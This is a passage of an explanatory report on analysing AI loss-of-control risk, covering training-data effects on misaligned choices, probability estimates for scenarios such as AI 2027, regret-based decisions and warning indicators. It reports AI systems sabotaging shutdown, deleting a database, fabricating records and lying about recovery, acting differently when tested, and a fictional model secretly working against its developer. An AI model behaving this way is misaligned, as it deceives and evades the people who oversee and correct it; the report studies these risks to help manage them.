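The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI that wanted power or survival. In one scenario, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers or to the model itself. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios, which were drawn from articles and similar sources. To test whether any effect would spread, the team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which were drawn from textbooks.

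| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AI made the model behave somewhat worse in the situations they described, but not in others. The documents about well-behaved AI improved its behaviour by far more, including in situations they didn't describe. Removing AI discussion also helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable text as well as alarming text, so the improvement can't be attributed to the absence of bad examples alone.

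Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, to make it helpful and safe. After that stage, the version trained on text about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They also report that other ways of adding such text produced a lasting increase in misaligned choices, so the reassuring result depends on how and when the text is added. The benefit of good examples lasted. With a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one.

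A model that picks the right answer from two options in this experiment may still behave badly over a long task with tools, where OpenAI's agents went wrong. The error bars reflect different wordings of the questions, not repeated training runs, each of which takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. A six-point gap could therefore be partly due to chance in training, but chance is much less likely to explain a 36-point gap. Larger models might also respond differently.

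The extra documents came to more than 5 billion tokens. A long scenario of 30,000 words is roughly 40,000 tokens, so it would take about 125,000 of them to match. One scenario is unlikely to have a measurable effect by itself, though a popular one generates a great deal of commentary. Results from the filtered model suggest that everything written about AI may together have a substantial effect.

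Tice and colleagues recommend adding good examples rather than trying to remove every bad one, which would let people keep publishing warnings. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident is to do some of both, by adding more training text about values and proper limits on behaviour and filtering out synthetic text that could encourage misalignment.

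## Whether to attach probabilities to scenarios

A developer that reads the list of about 30 ways to lose control of a coding agent will want to know which to fix first. This usually means estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. People who study AI losses disagree about whether anyone can make such estimates honestly. Some leave probabilities out, some give them only for the consequences of a particular policy, and some calculate them step by step along a pathway. A few describe one future in detail and present it as their best guess.

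### Leaving the numbers out

To calculate the probability of a pathway, an analyst needs a standard way to divide it into steps and some evidence of how often each step occurs. Carlucci and colleagues point out that both exist for cyberattacks, where security researchers have decades of records and a shared catalogue of attackers' methods, ATT&CK. For loss of control, analysts have not agreed on the steps, tests of what AI systems are inclined to do are immature, and no catastrophes have occurred.

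A record with no catastrophes is weak evidence that their probability is low. If the probability were 26% a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of ten years without a catastrophe (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a decade without one is barely enough to rule out a probability that high.

Leveson thinks that engineers estimate likelihood badly even when they have records. She criticizes the risk matrix, a grid on which analysts place each event by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and probability, from improbable to frequent. Each cell gives a rating such as "high" or "medium". *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) describes an official assessment of the Black Hawk military helicopter that rated the loss of flight information on the crew's displays as catastrophic but improbable. The assessors based the "improbable" rating on duplicate hardware and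 rigorous programming. But duplicates share any design error, and rigorous programming can faithfully implement a bad specification. The assessors also rated a loss of communication as relatively unlikely, although one had contributed to a friendly-fire accident involving Black Hawks in 1994.

In another project, a naval vessel entered service on the basis of its official assessment, while the people in charge ignored an STPA analysis. The vessel hit a nuclear submarine within two months. Leveson says only that the accident "sounds like" one of the STPA scenarios. She calls her evidence anecdotal, and it comes from projects in which her own method, STPA, was the alternative.

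The grid can also mislead when every estimate is right. For example, a hypothetical matrix might divide probabilities at 10% and losses at £100 million. It would put a risk with an 11% probability and a £110 million loss in the worst cell, but a risk with a 9% probability and a £900 million loss in a milder one, although the second risk's expected loss of £81 million is nearly seven times the first's.

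Leveson would rank causes by the strength of the available controls, in keeping with her definition of risk. Causes that designers can eliminate would rank first, followed by those they can make rarer, those that people can detect and deal with when they occur, and finally those that only training and procedures can control. This would give the developer of the coding agent somewhere to start, but it doesn't account for how often a cause arises. A daily fault and a once-a-century fault would get the same rank if training were the only defence against both.

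Analysts who decline to rank their findings, as Carlucci and colleagues did, also leave the ranking to others. A regulator without a developer's internal records still has to decide what to inspect first, and may well start with whatever is easiest to imagine.

### Forecasts tied to a policy

In 2023 Metaculus tried to give policymakers a narrower kind of estimate through a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. It ran the workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in the development of leading AI systems. About 20 people took part, including AI experts and professional forecasters.

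The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 around two uncertainties. The first was how fast AI would take off and whether one developer or several would lead, and the second was whether laboratories and countries would cooperate or compete. The experts named developments that would make each scenario more likely, and the group ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the group looked for American policies and agreements between laboratories that might make a difference, and then made forecasts about them.

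One pair of forecasts concerned hardware policy. The group estimated a 51% probability in one case, and 68% in the other, that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The lower figure presumably assumes tighter hardware controls. An official can use the 17-point gap without guessing whether her government will adopt the policy.

But only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". A median of so few answers moves easily. If five people answer 20%, 40%, 51%, 75% and 90%, the median is 51%, and removing the middle answer raises it to 57.5%.

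The number of leading developers isn't a loss, either. Fewer developers might race less, or one of them might gain too much power. To judge whether the policy makes a catastrophe less likely, an official also needs a much harder forecast of how the number of developers affects that risk.

Unlike the percentages, the scenarios showed how an outcome might come about. In one group's story, terrorists in 2026 use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the outcry leads to a treaty that bans the largest training runs. Even a reader who doubts every step can learn from the story what might make governments agree to a pause.

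Foresight Institute, a non-profit, later used the name AI Pathways for a separate project with two hopeful scenarios for 2035. Its *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes them as "not predictions or endorsements", but the institute also worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about their milestones. This seems a good compromise for explorative scenarios, because forecasters can score their predictions about the milestones while the scenarios remain claims about what is possible.

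### Numbers for every step

*A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis*, published by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum in 2017, uses a fault tree, a diagram that begins with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. The analyst multiplies probabilities where several things must all go wrong, and combines them as alternatives where any one is enough. The tree covers an AI system that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, and its developers' efforts to keep it safe. Barrett and Baum added influence diagrams, which show where people could intervene, and offered the model as a foundation for later estimates.

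Two people who disagree about the total probability can use a probability tree to find the branch where their estimates differ. But they can underestimate the risk if they treat safeguards as independent when they aren't. Suppose that containment and monitoring each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time. If a rushed release disables both 5% of the time, the probability that both fail is at least 5%, which can't be determined from the two separate failure rates.

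The non-profit SaferAI published a more concrete attempt in 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Its nine models divide cyberattacks into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and include how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated these changes, starting from AI systems' scores on hacking tests. A computer then drew values from the estimated ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of outcomes.

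The basic calculation multiplies the four factors. With invented numbers,

without AI: 100 groups × 5 attacks × 2% success × £1 million = £10 million a year

with AI: 120 groups × 8 attacks × 3% success × £1 million = £28.8 million a year

The damage nearly triples, although no single factor rises by more than 60%. An expert who looked at each change separately could easily miss this. Errors also multiply, so if all four estimates are too low by a factor of two, the damage estimate is too low by a factor of sixteen.

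The weakest step is probably the one from a test score to a real attack. A model that solves hacking puzzles has not yet faced defenders who notice and respond, and a language model asked to imitate an expert may only repeat what experts have already written. SaferAI defends the approach by arguing that a published number lets critics say exactly which estimate they reject. Jakub Kryś worked on the cyber models and is also one of Carlucci's co-authors, so that team's refusal to put numbers on loss of control comes from the state of the evidence rather than a general dislike of numbers.

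Insurers have some practice estimating losses from events that have never happened. In 2024, a US federal programme asked them what they would lose if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at a specified hour and wind speed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this practice to AI. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The Atlanta request asked only about cost, so estimating probabilities would be new, and it would also be harder.

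The simplest version of their model adds up the cost of every event in a period. The average yearly loss is then the number of events expected in a year multiplied by the average cost of one. Suppose a company has two small AI accidents a year at £1 million each, so its recorded losses average £2 million a year. The scenario writers then describe a disaster that would cost £2 billion, and the underwriters expect it once in 200 years. That adds £10 million to the average yearly loss, five times the amount from the recorded accidents.

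The calculation shows why a company shouldn't rely on its own history, but the result depends almost entirely on the underwriters' estimate of "once in 200 years". If that estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the disaster could add as little as £1 million or as much as £100 million. Carpenter and colleagues also hope that underwriters will restrain excessive pessimism by giving implausible stories little weight. They might, but underwriters have no claims data for an AI catastrophe and may dismiss a story because they are less imaginative than its writers.

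### AI 2027, one path as a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. Its systems can do the work of its best programmers by March 2027 and of its best researchers by August. By December they far surpass people at every cognitive task. A Chinese rival is two months behind, with help from a stolen model. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. Someone leaks the team's memo to the press in October, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

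The story splits there into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, which Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, summarises. In the race ending, the AI system eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, the government puts more resources into alignment and people survive. Many of them live on a basic income, and power concentrates among those who own or control AI.

*AI 2027* states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is not a recommendation. Its authors wrote it one period at a time, asking what would come next, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This process produced the race ending. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome, and tried to describe the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down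 is the better choice for the committee, but they don't endorse much of what follows in either ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their later recommendations include an international deal to slow the race to superintelligence.

The two endings therefore make different claims. The race is a best guess, and the slowdown is closer to a conditional forecast. Anyone who gives each a 50% chance has supplied numbers that the authors didn't. One reader, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, finds only the race realistic and thinks the slowdown needs "wildly optimistic miracles". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.)

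Even the best guess is very unlikely to come true in full, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said the team chose what it considered most likely on the main questions, then had to fill in details it considered unlikely. He recalled giving the specific goals of the AI systems in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

The date needs similar care. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and 45% after that or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls in 2029, and she sees an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

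AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records how the medians moved after publication:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used a different milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI systems were improving at long coding tasks faster than he had expected. In August the team's dates moved slightly earlier still.

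AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also compared the scenario with events, and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. The best score on a well-known programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, rather than the predicted three to nine.

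The 65% depends on how the team combined the results. It averaged within categories first, because seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. A plain average over all the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. In August the team reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario. A single speed also assumes that the world is on roughly the same path as the scenario, and the much closer race between companies may be a sign that it isn't.

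The newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. It calculates that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

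All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly an AI system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

The update rests heavily on one rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure were 1.3, AI's share of the acceleration would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The scenario reaches about that level in early 2026, when AI speeds up the half of progress that comes from better algorithms by 50%. So at the low end of METR's range, reality would be behind the scenario instead of ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors,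 though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten, but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility, and advises against any plan that fails if superintelligence arrives later.

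Nobody could have graded a vaguer scenario this way, and the authors deserve credit for publishing their misses. But in about a year and a half, Kokotajlo's expected dates have moved almost three years later and then earlier again, even allowing for the different milestones. A planner would be unwise to rely on any single date from this series. The November forecast also no longer applies if governments or companies slow AI down, as its authors are urging them to do.

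### Schneider's demand and the reply

Climate researchers argued in 2001 about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions, none of which assumed new policies to limit warming, and had declined to say which were more likely. Its projections for warming by 2100 ranged from 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius.

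The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* to scenarios without probabilities, arguing that policymakers could not judge a danger without some idea of how likely it was. If the experts who knew the scenarios best gave no probabilities, he argued, people who knew less would supply their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied there that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, but that societies do not repeat themselves and people can change course when they learn where they are heading. They also feared that experts' guesses would be mistaken for knowledge.

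Schneider was right that readers would assign their own probabilities. Within months, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper had treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 degrees. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how the scenario writers happened to divide up the future. Of the British government's five AI scenarios for 2030, two have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off, so equal weights give slow progress a 40% chance. If officials had merged the two slow scenarios, that chance would have been 25%, with no new evidence about AI.

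Insurers put probabilities on human choices whenever they price theft cover, so Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument is too broad if it means that nobody can ever do so. The argument is much stronger when the choice belongs to the reader of the scenario. For example, a hospital may be deciding whether to buy generators in case the grid company's AI system causes a blackout. The hospital doesn't control the company's night staffing, so it needs a probability that includes a guess about that staffing. The company's director decides the staffing himself, so he instead needs forecasts conditional on each staffing choice.

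The fear of hidden assumptions was justified too. Wigley and Raper stated that their range applied to a world without climate policy. Someone who repeats the range without that condition turns it into a prediction that governments will do nothing, much as people later did with a high-emissions scenario. Readers could misinterpret the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues in the same way if they drop the words about a deliberate slowdown. The best answer to both sides is probably to give probabilities where evidence supports them and to state which policies each one assumes.

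### Probabilities of human extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction from AI. A forecaster can count similar past events, but none are similar enough. She can calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Or she can rely on judgement, but they see no reason for a government to treat the resulting number as more than a feeling expressed with false precision.

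Skilled forecasters have good records on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and that nobody can check small probabilities of rare events in a reasonable time. They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a probability estimate reasonable people can reject is a poor reason.

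The available estimates support the objection that such probabilities are unreliable. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on other questions, gave 0.38%. The groups exchanged arguments for months, but their medians still differed by about a factor of eight.

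Defenders of such numbers reply that people have to act anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued earlier in 2024, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, that a probability clearly expresses how strongly someone believes something, even about a unique event, and that vaguer words only hide the belief. Decisions can also reveal the probabilities people assume. A director who weighs only the costs and refuses to spend £100 million on staff who would help prevent a £2 billion blackout is acting as though they would cut its probability by less than five percentage points.

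This reply is convincing about individual decisions, but it doesn't show that a government should base a law on anyone's probability estimate. A belief that Alexander states clearly can still be badly founded. For extinction, the calculation also needs a value for the loss, and people disagree about that even more than about the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

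Their objection is much weaker against other kinds of forecast. For example, people can count how often a given model helps an attacker succeed next year, so a forecaster who gets the number wrong will find out. The weakness of extinction estimates is not a good reason to ignore such forecasts.

### Scenarios and estimates in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those who follow its safety and security chapter develop scenarios first and then make estimates.

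A developer that signs the Code first identifies the systemic risks from its model. Four are compulsory: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then develops scenarios for each risk, choosing an appropriate number and level of detail. Next it uses those scenarios to model the risk and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Finally it compares the result with the criteria it set in advance for acceptable risk.

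The Code allows a developer to express an estimate as a word such as "moderate", a position on a risk matrix, a range of probabilities and costs, or a full probability distribution. A developer with no good data on loss of control could give a verbal estimate without inventing a figure. But a developer could also choose the kind of risk matrix that Leveson criticises and hide a great deal of uncertainty in a single cell.

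Describing scenarios before estimating their probabilities makes sense because each estimate has to refer to a specific event. "Loss of control" could mean an agent that ignores a stop command for an hour or one that nobody ever stops, and these differ enormously in likelihood and harm. Once the developer has described them separately, an outside reviewer can ask which safeguards each estimate depends on and what would happen if those safeguards failed.

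The Code, however, calls for an estimate of each risk as a whole, and a few scenarios rarely cover a whole risk. A developer that adds up the probabilities of its three scenarios will leave out every pathway it didn't think of. It would do better to state how much of its estimate comes from the scenarios and how much it has added for everything else. The second figure will be a guess, but stating it lets reviewers challenge it.

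The developer holds the internal records that Carlucci and colleagues lacked, so the absence of public data does not justify omitting the probability. But the developer has a commercial interest in a low estimate, and an outsider who sees only the word "moderate" cannot tell whether the records support that rating.

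## Choosing what to do without knowing which scenario will occur

The director of the grid company could read an excellent set of scenarios and still not know what to spend money on. His extra night staff were worth £100 million if the chance of a blackout was 30%, but a waste of money if it was 1%. He can't work out which is closer to the truth from scenarios without likelihoods, so he might reasonably question whether they are useful.

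People responsible for an AI system can use scenario analysis even if they don't know which scenario will occur. They can compare how each action would turn out in each scenario. They can also turn the hazards into limits that the system must stay within, or choose signs that will show them which pathway events are following.

### Comparing actions by regret

Suppose the company can wait, add moderate controls, or add strict controls. Moderate controls might include an independent check on the AI system's sensor readings. Strict controls also keep enough trained staff on every shift to run the grid by hand. In scenario A, the system works well. In B, an update makes it misread a sensor, and in C, attackers feed it false readings. The table gives an invented loss for each option in each scenario, in millions of pounds, including the cost of the controls.

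| Action | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Moderate controls | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Strict controls | 40 | 30 | 30 |

No action is best everywhere. To compare them, the analyst can calculate regret:

regret = loss from an action − loss from the best action in that scenario

If the director waits and B happens, he loses 100 when he could have lost 30, so his regret is 70.

| Action | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Maximum regret |
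|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Moderate controls | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Strict controls | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Under the usual rule, minimax regret, he picks the action with the smallest maximum regret. He therefore chooses moderate controls, without anyone having to estimate how likely each scenario is.

The analyst adds scenario D, in which the neighbouring grids use the same AI system and fail at the same moment, so none of them can send power for a restart.

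| Action | Loss in D | Regret in D | New maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Moderate controls | 180 | 130 | 130 |
| Strict controls | 50 | 0 | 40 |

Strict controls now win by a wide margin, although A, B and C have not changed and nobody has claimed that D is likely. They win only because the analyst chose to include D.

Giving D a high enough probability would have had the same effect. If A, B and C are equally likely, the average loss is £26.7 million under moderate controls and £33.3 million under strict controls. If D is also possible and the other three share the remaining probability equally, strict controls have the lower average loss once D's probability exceeds about 5%. An analyst who includes D and applies the regret rule therefore makes the same choice as someone who thinks D's probability is above that level, though she may believe she has made no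 judgement about likelihood.

She could not have changed the choice by adding just any disaster, though. If strict controls also lost 180 in D, both kinds of control would have zero regret there, and moderate controls would again be the choice. An extreme scenario affects the choice only if different actions lead to different losses in it. The choice therefore depends as much on the figure of 50, which is a conditional forecast, as on the decision to include D.

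The list of actions can matter as much as the list of scenarios. If the company facing A, B and C could also shut the AI system down, it would lose 200 in A and nothing in B or C. Shutting down would have a maximum regret of 200, making it the worst choice under the rule. But it would lower the best available loss in B to zero, which would raise the maximum regret of moderate controls from 10 to 40, the same as for strict controls. Many people find it odd that adding the worst option can change the ranking of the others.

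### Starting from the plan instead of the scenarios

Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios but not others, so someone has to judge which scenarios are more likely. Analysts using robust decision making (RDM), a method from RAND, put off that judgement until they know which likelihoods would change the decision.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes using computers to stress-test strategies against a huge number of plausible futures. The analyst models a plan under many combinations of assumptions and looks for what the cases where the plan fails have in common. The description of those cases becomes the scenario.

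The company with the backlog of unreviewed AI actions is a small example. The backlog started at 100, the company planned to clear 30% of the reported backlog each month, and a loss followed if the real backlog passed 130. The analyst doesn't know how fast the backlog grows or how old the reports are, so she tries monthly growth of 10%, 20% and 30% with reporting delays of zero to six months, which gives 21 combinations. She also tries a larger team that clears 40% each month.

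| Monthly growth | Longest safe delay, clearing 30% | Longest safe delay, clearing 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 20% | 5 months | 6 months |
| 30% | 1 month | 3 months |

The original plan fails in six of the 21 combinations, and five of those six have growth of 30% and reports at least two months old. The analyst has found a scenario, fast growth with slow reports, without having to think of it in advance. RDM addresses the problem with scenario D because its search finds the extreme cases that matter to the plan.

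The larger team fails in three of the 21 combinations instead of six. These counts don't give the probability of failure, for the reason Betz gave about counting energy scenarios. But the analyst can now ask whether a probability is above a threshold, which is much easier than estimating it. If the larger team costs an extra £1 million and a loss costs £50 million, the team is worth hiring when the three combinations in which only the larger team avoids a loss have a combined probability above 2%. A manager who would refuse to estimate that probability may still be quite sure that it is above 2%.

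RDM can also help when people disagree about what to count as a loss. Whoever fills in a regret table has to combine deaths, money and public trust into one number. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes RDM as a way to analyse several objectives at once, so a planner can see that one option saves money while another saves lives.

Some of the weakness remains because the analyst still chooses the ranges and the model, even though she no longer chooses individual scenarios. If she had assumed that growth could not exceed 20%, the original plan would have failed in only one of 14 combinations and looked nearly sound. Searching thousands of futures also requires a model that a computer can run. Climate and water planners often have one, but most AI scenarios are prose. RDM is probably most useful in AI for narrow questions, such as how many reviewers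 a company needs, and least useful for questions like who will govern superintelligence.

### Turning hazards into constraints

A company can also act on a hazard without comparing scenarios. An STPA analyst restates a hazard as a constraint that the system must always meet. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives examples such as keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart and storing a highly reactive chemical below a maximum temperature. An engineer can design to either constraint without knowing what might bring two aircraft too close together or overheat the chemical.

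The director could require that grid staff be able to take manual control within 30 minutes of any fault in the AI system. That would help against most of the eight pathways to a blackout, and perhaps against one that nobody has listed. Leveson similarly says that engineers can often protect against a hazard without knowing all its causes, although the protection may be less efficient.

The designers of the Fukushima nuclear plant built a sea wall to withstand the events they considered likely. In Leveson's view that was reasonable, but someone planning for the worst case would also have tried to ensure that a breach of the wall didn't cut off all the plant's power. If the plant could have kept some power after a breach, the designers' estimate of the likely wave height would have mattered much less.

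Leveson replaces likelihood with what she calls vulnerability when deciding which hazards deserve a constraint or a check. An analyst keeps an assumption on the list if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and that is the only test. Leveson would leave out a meteorite hitting an aircraft, because it has never happened and nothing has made it more plausible. She admits that plausibility stands in for likelihood here, but thinks people make smaller errors with two categories than with precise figures. For the lithium-ion batteries on its 787, for instance, Boeing assumed one event in 10 million flight hours, but there were two in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

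Her test helps prevent people from dismissing a hazard too early, but it is much less useful for deciding how strict a constraint should be. Taking over the grid within five minutes would be safer than within 30 but would cost far more, and the director can't choose between them just by knowing that a fault is plausible. Leveson doesn't claim that every plausible hazard justifies expensive controls, so the director still has to do some weighing of costs against likelihood at this stage.

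Constraints can also conflict. At Moerdijk, the automatic system could keep liquid out of the flare only by trapping gas in the reactor. Each constraint was sensible, but the designers had given the system no safe way to meet both.

A constraint is useful when somebody can enforce and check it. "The model must be safe" cannot be enforced or checked. When OpenAI resumed training in October 2026 with its models cut off from the live internet, it set a constraint that engineers could implement and inspectors could test. Such a constraint also covers escape routes that agents have not yet found, as long as the barrier holds.

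### Seven signs of lost control

Controls can fail, so companies and governments also need signs that something is going wrong. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a list for AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that American intelligence analysts used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. They distinguish an indicator, which is a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, which is a documented case of it. They propose seven indicators:

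- **Scheming:** the system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to behave as they want.
- **Manipulation:** it singles out and exploits vulnerable users or poorly supervised settings.
- **Deception:** it systematically gives people false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
- **Self-preservation:** it tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond what it has been allowed.
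- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** its good behaviour gradually degrades through use and updates.

Researchers have seen all seven, though often only in experiments. In one set of trials by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. To illustrate goal misgeneralisation, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a game-playing system trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the system ignored it and kept moving right.

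Some of these indicators are much easier to spot than others. A security team can count unexpected network connections, which are a sign of unauthorised resource acquisition. Detecting scheming requires judging what a system is trying to do, and two careful observers could disagree. Tests can also miss it. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested, so a clean test result is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

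The list is also narrower than the paper's account of lost control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss people gradually surrendering control to AI systems, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, but all seven indicators concern misbehaviour by an AI system. If every system did exactly what its owner wanted while people lost their jobs and political influence, none of the seven would appear. To track that pathway, a government would need other indicators, such as labour's share of national income.

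The institute combines the indicators into warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that agree, and Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. At Level 5, control has fundamentally broken down and harm is widespread.

Level 4, "severe", is hard to apply because its description lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm without making clear whether one of these is enough. In 2025, a coding system wiped a production database, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. If three indicators in one case are enough, this quickly contained accident at one company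 brought the world to Level 4 in 2025, but if all the conditions must hold, it falls well short. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

The institute plans to keep monitoring the risk, but the paper doesn't specify a response for each level and leaves concrete ways of reducing the risk to later publications. The current framework gives people a shared vocabulary for incidents, but an official who learned that the level had risen from 2 to 3 would not know what to do differently.

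### What makes an indicator usable

An indicator is usable when it has a threshold, someone responsible for watching it, and a response agreed in advance. One of the worst industrial accidents in history shows what can happen without them. In 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas. Auditors had reported most of the faulty equipment and practices two years earlier, but the company never made sure they were corrected. According to Leveson, when the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, probably to save money, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so the alarm could no longer give early warning.

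Collecting more data wouldn't necessarily have helped. NASA was gathering 600 safety measurements a month on the Space Shuttle just before it lost Columbia, and Leveson reports that none of them helped predict the accident.

Leveson proposes starting from the assumptions that a system's safety depends on, an idea from a planning method that RAND developed for the US Army. RDM draws on the same method. For each assumption that could fail, the analyst writes down how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. At Moerdijk, the crucial assumption was that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene. She suggests that even a simple check for changes in the catalyst could have warned the plant. Monitoring for leaks, as chemical companies commonly do, would have given no information about the catalyst.

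Assumptions about how people will behave can be just as important. After losing the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up an independent authority to approve exceptions to its safety requirements. This works only if engineers use it, and they may bypass it if approvals take too long. Leveson therefore suggests tracking approval times. If they rise significantly, managers should find out why and reduce them, ideally before anyone skips a review.

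The same approach gives three indicators for the invented companies. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Assumption | Check and threshold | Who watches | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
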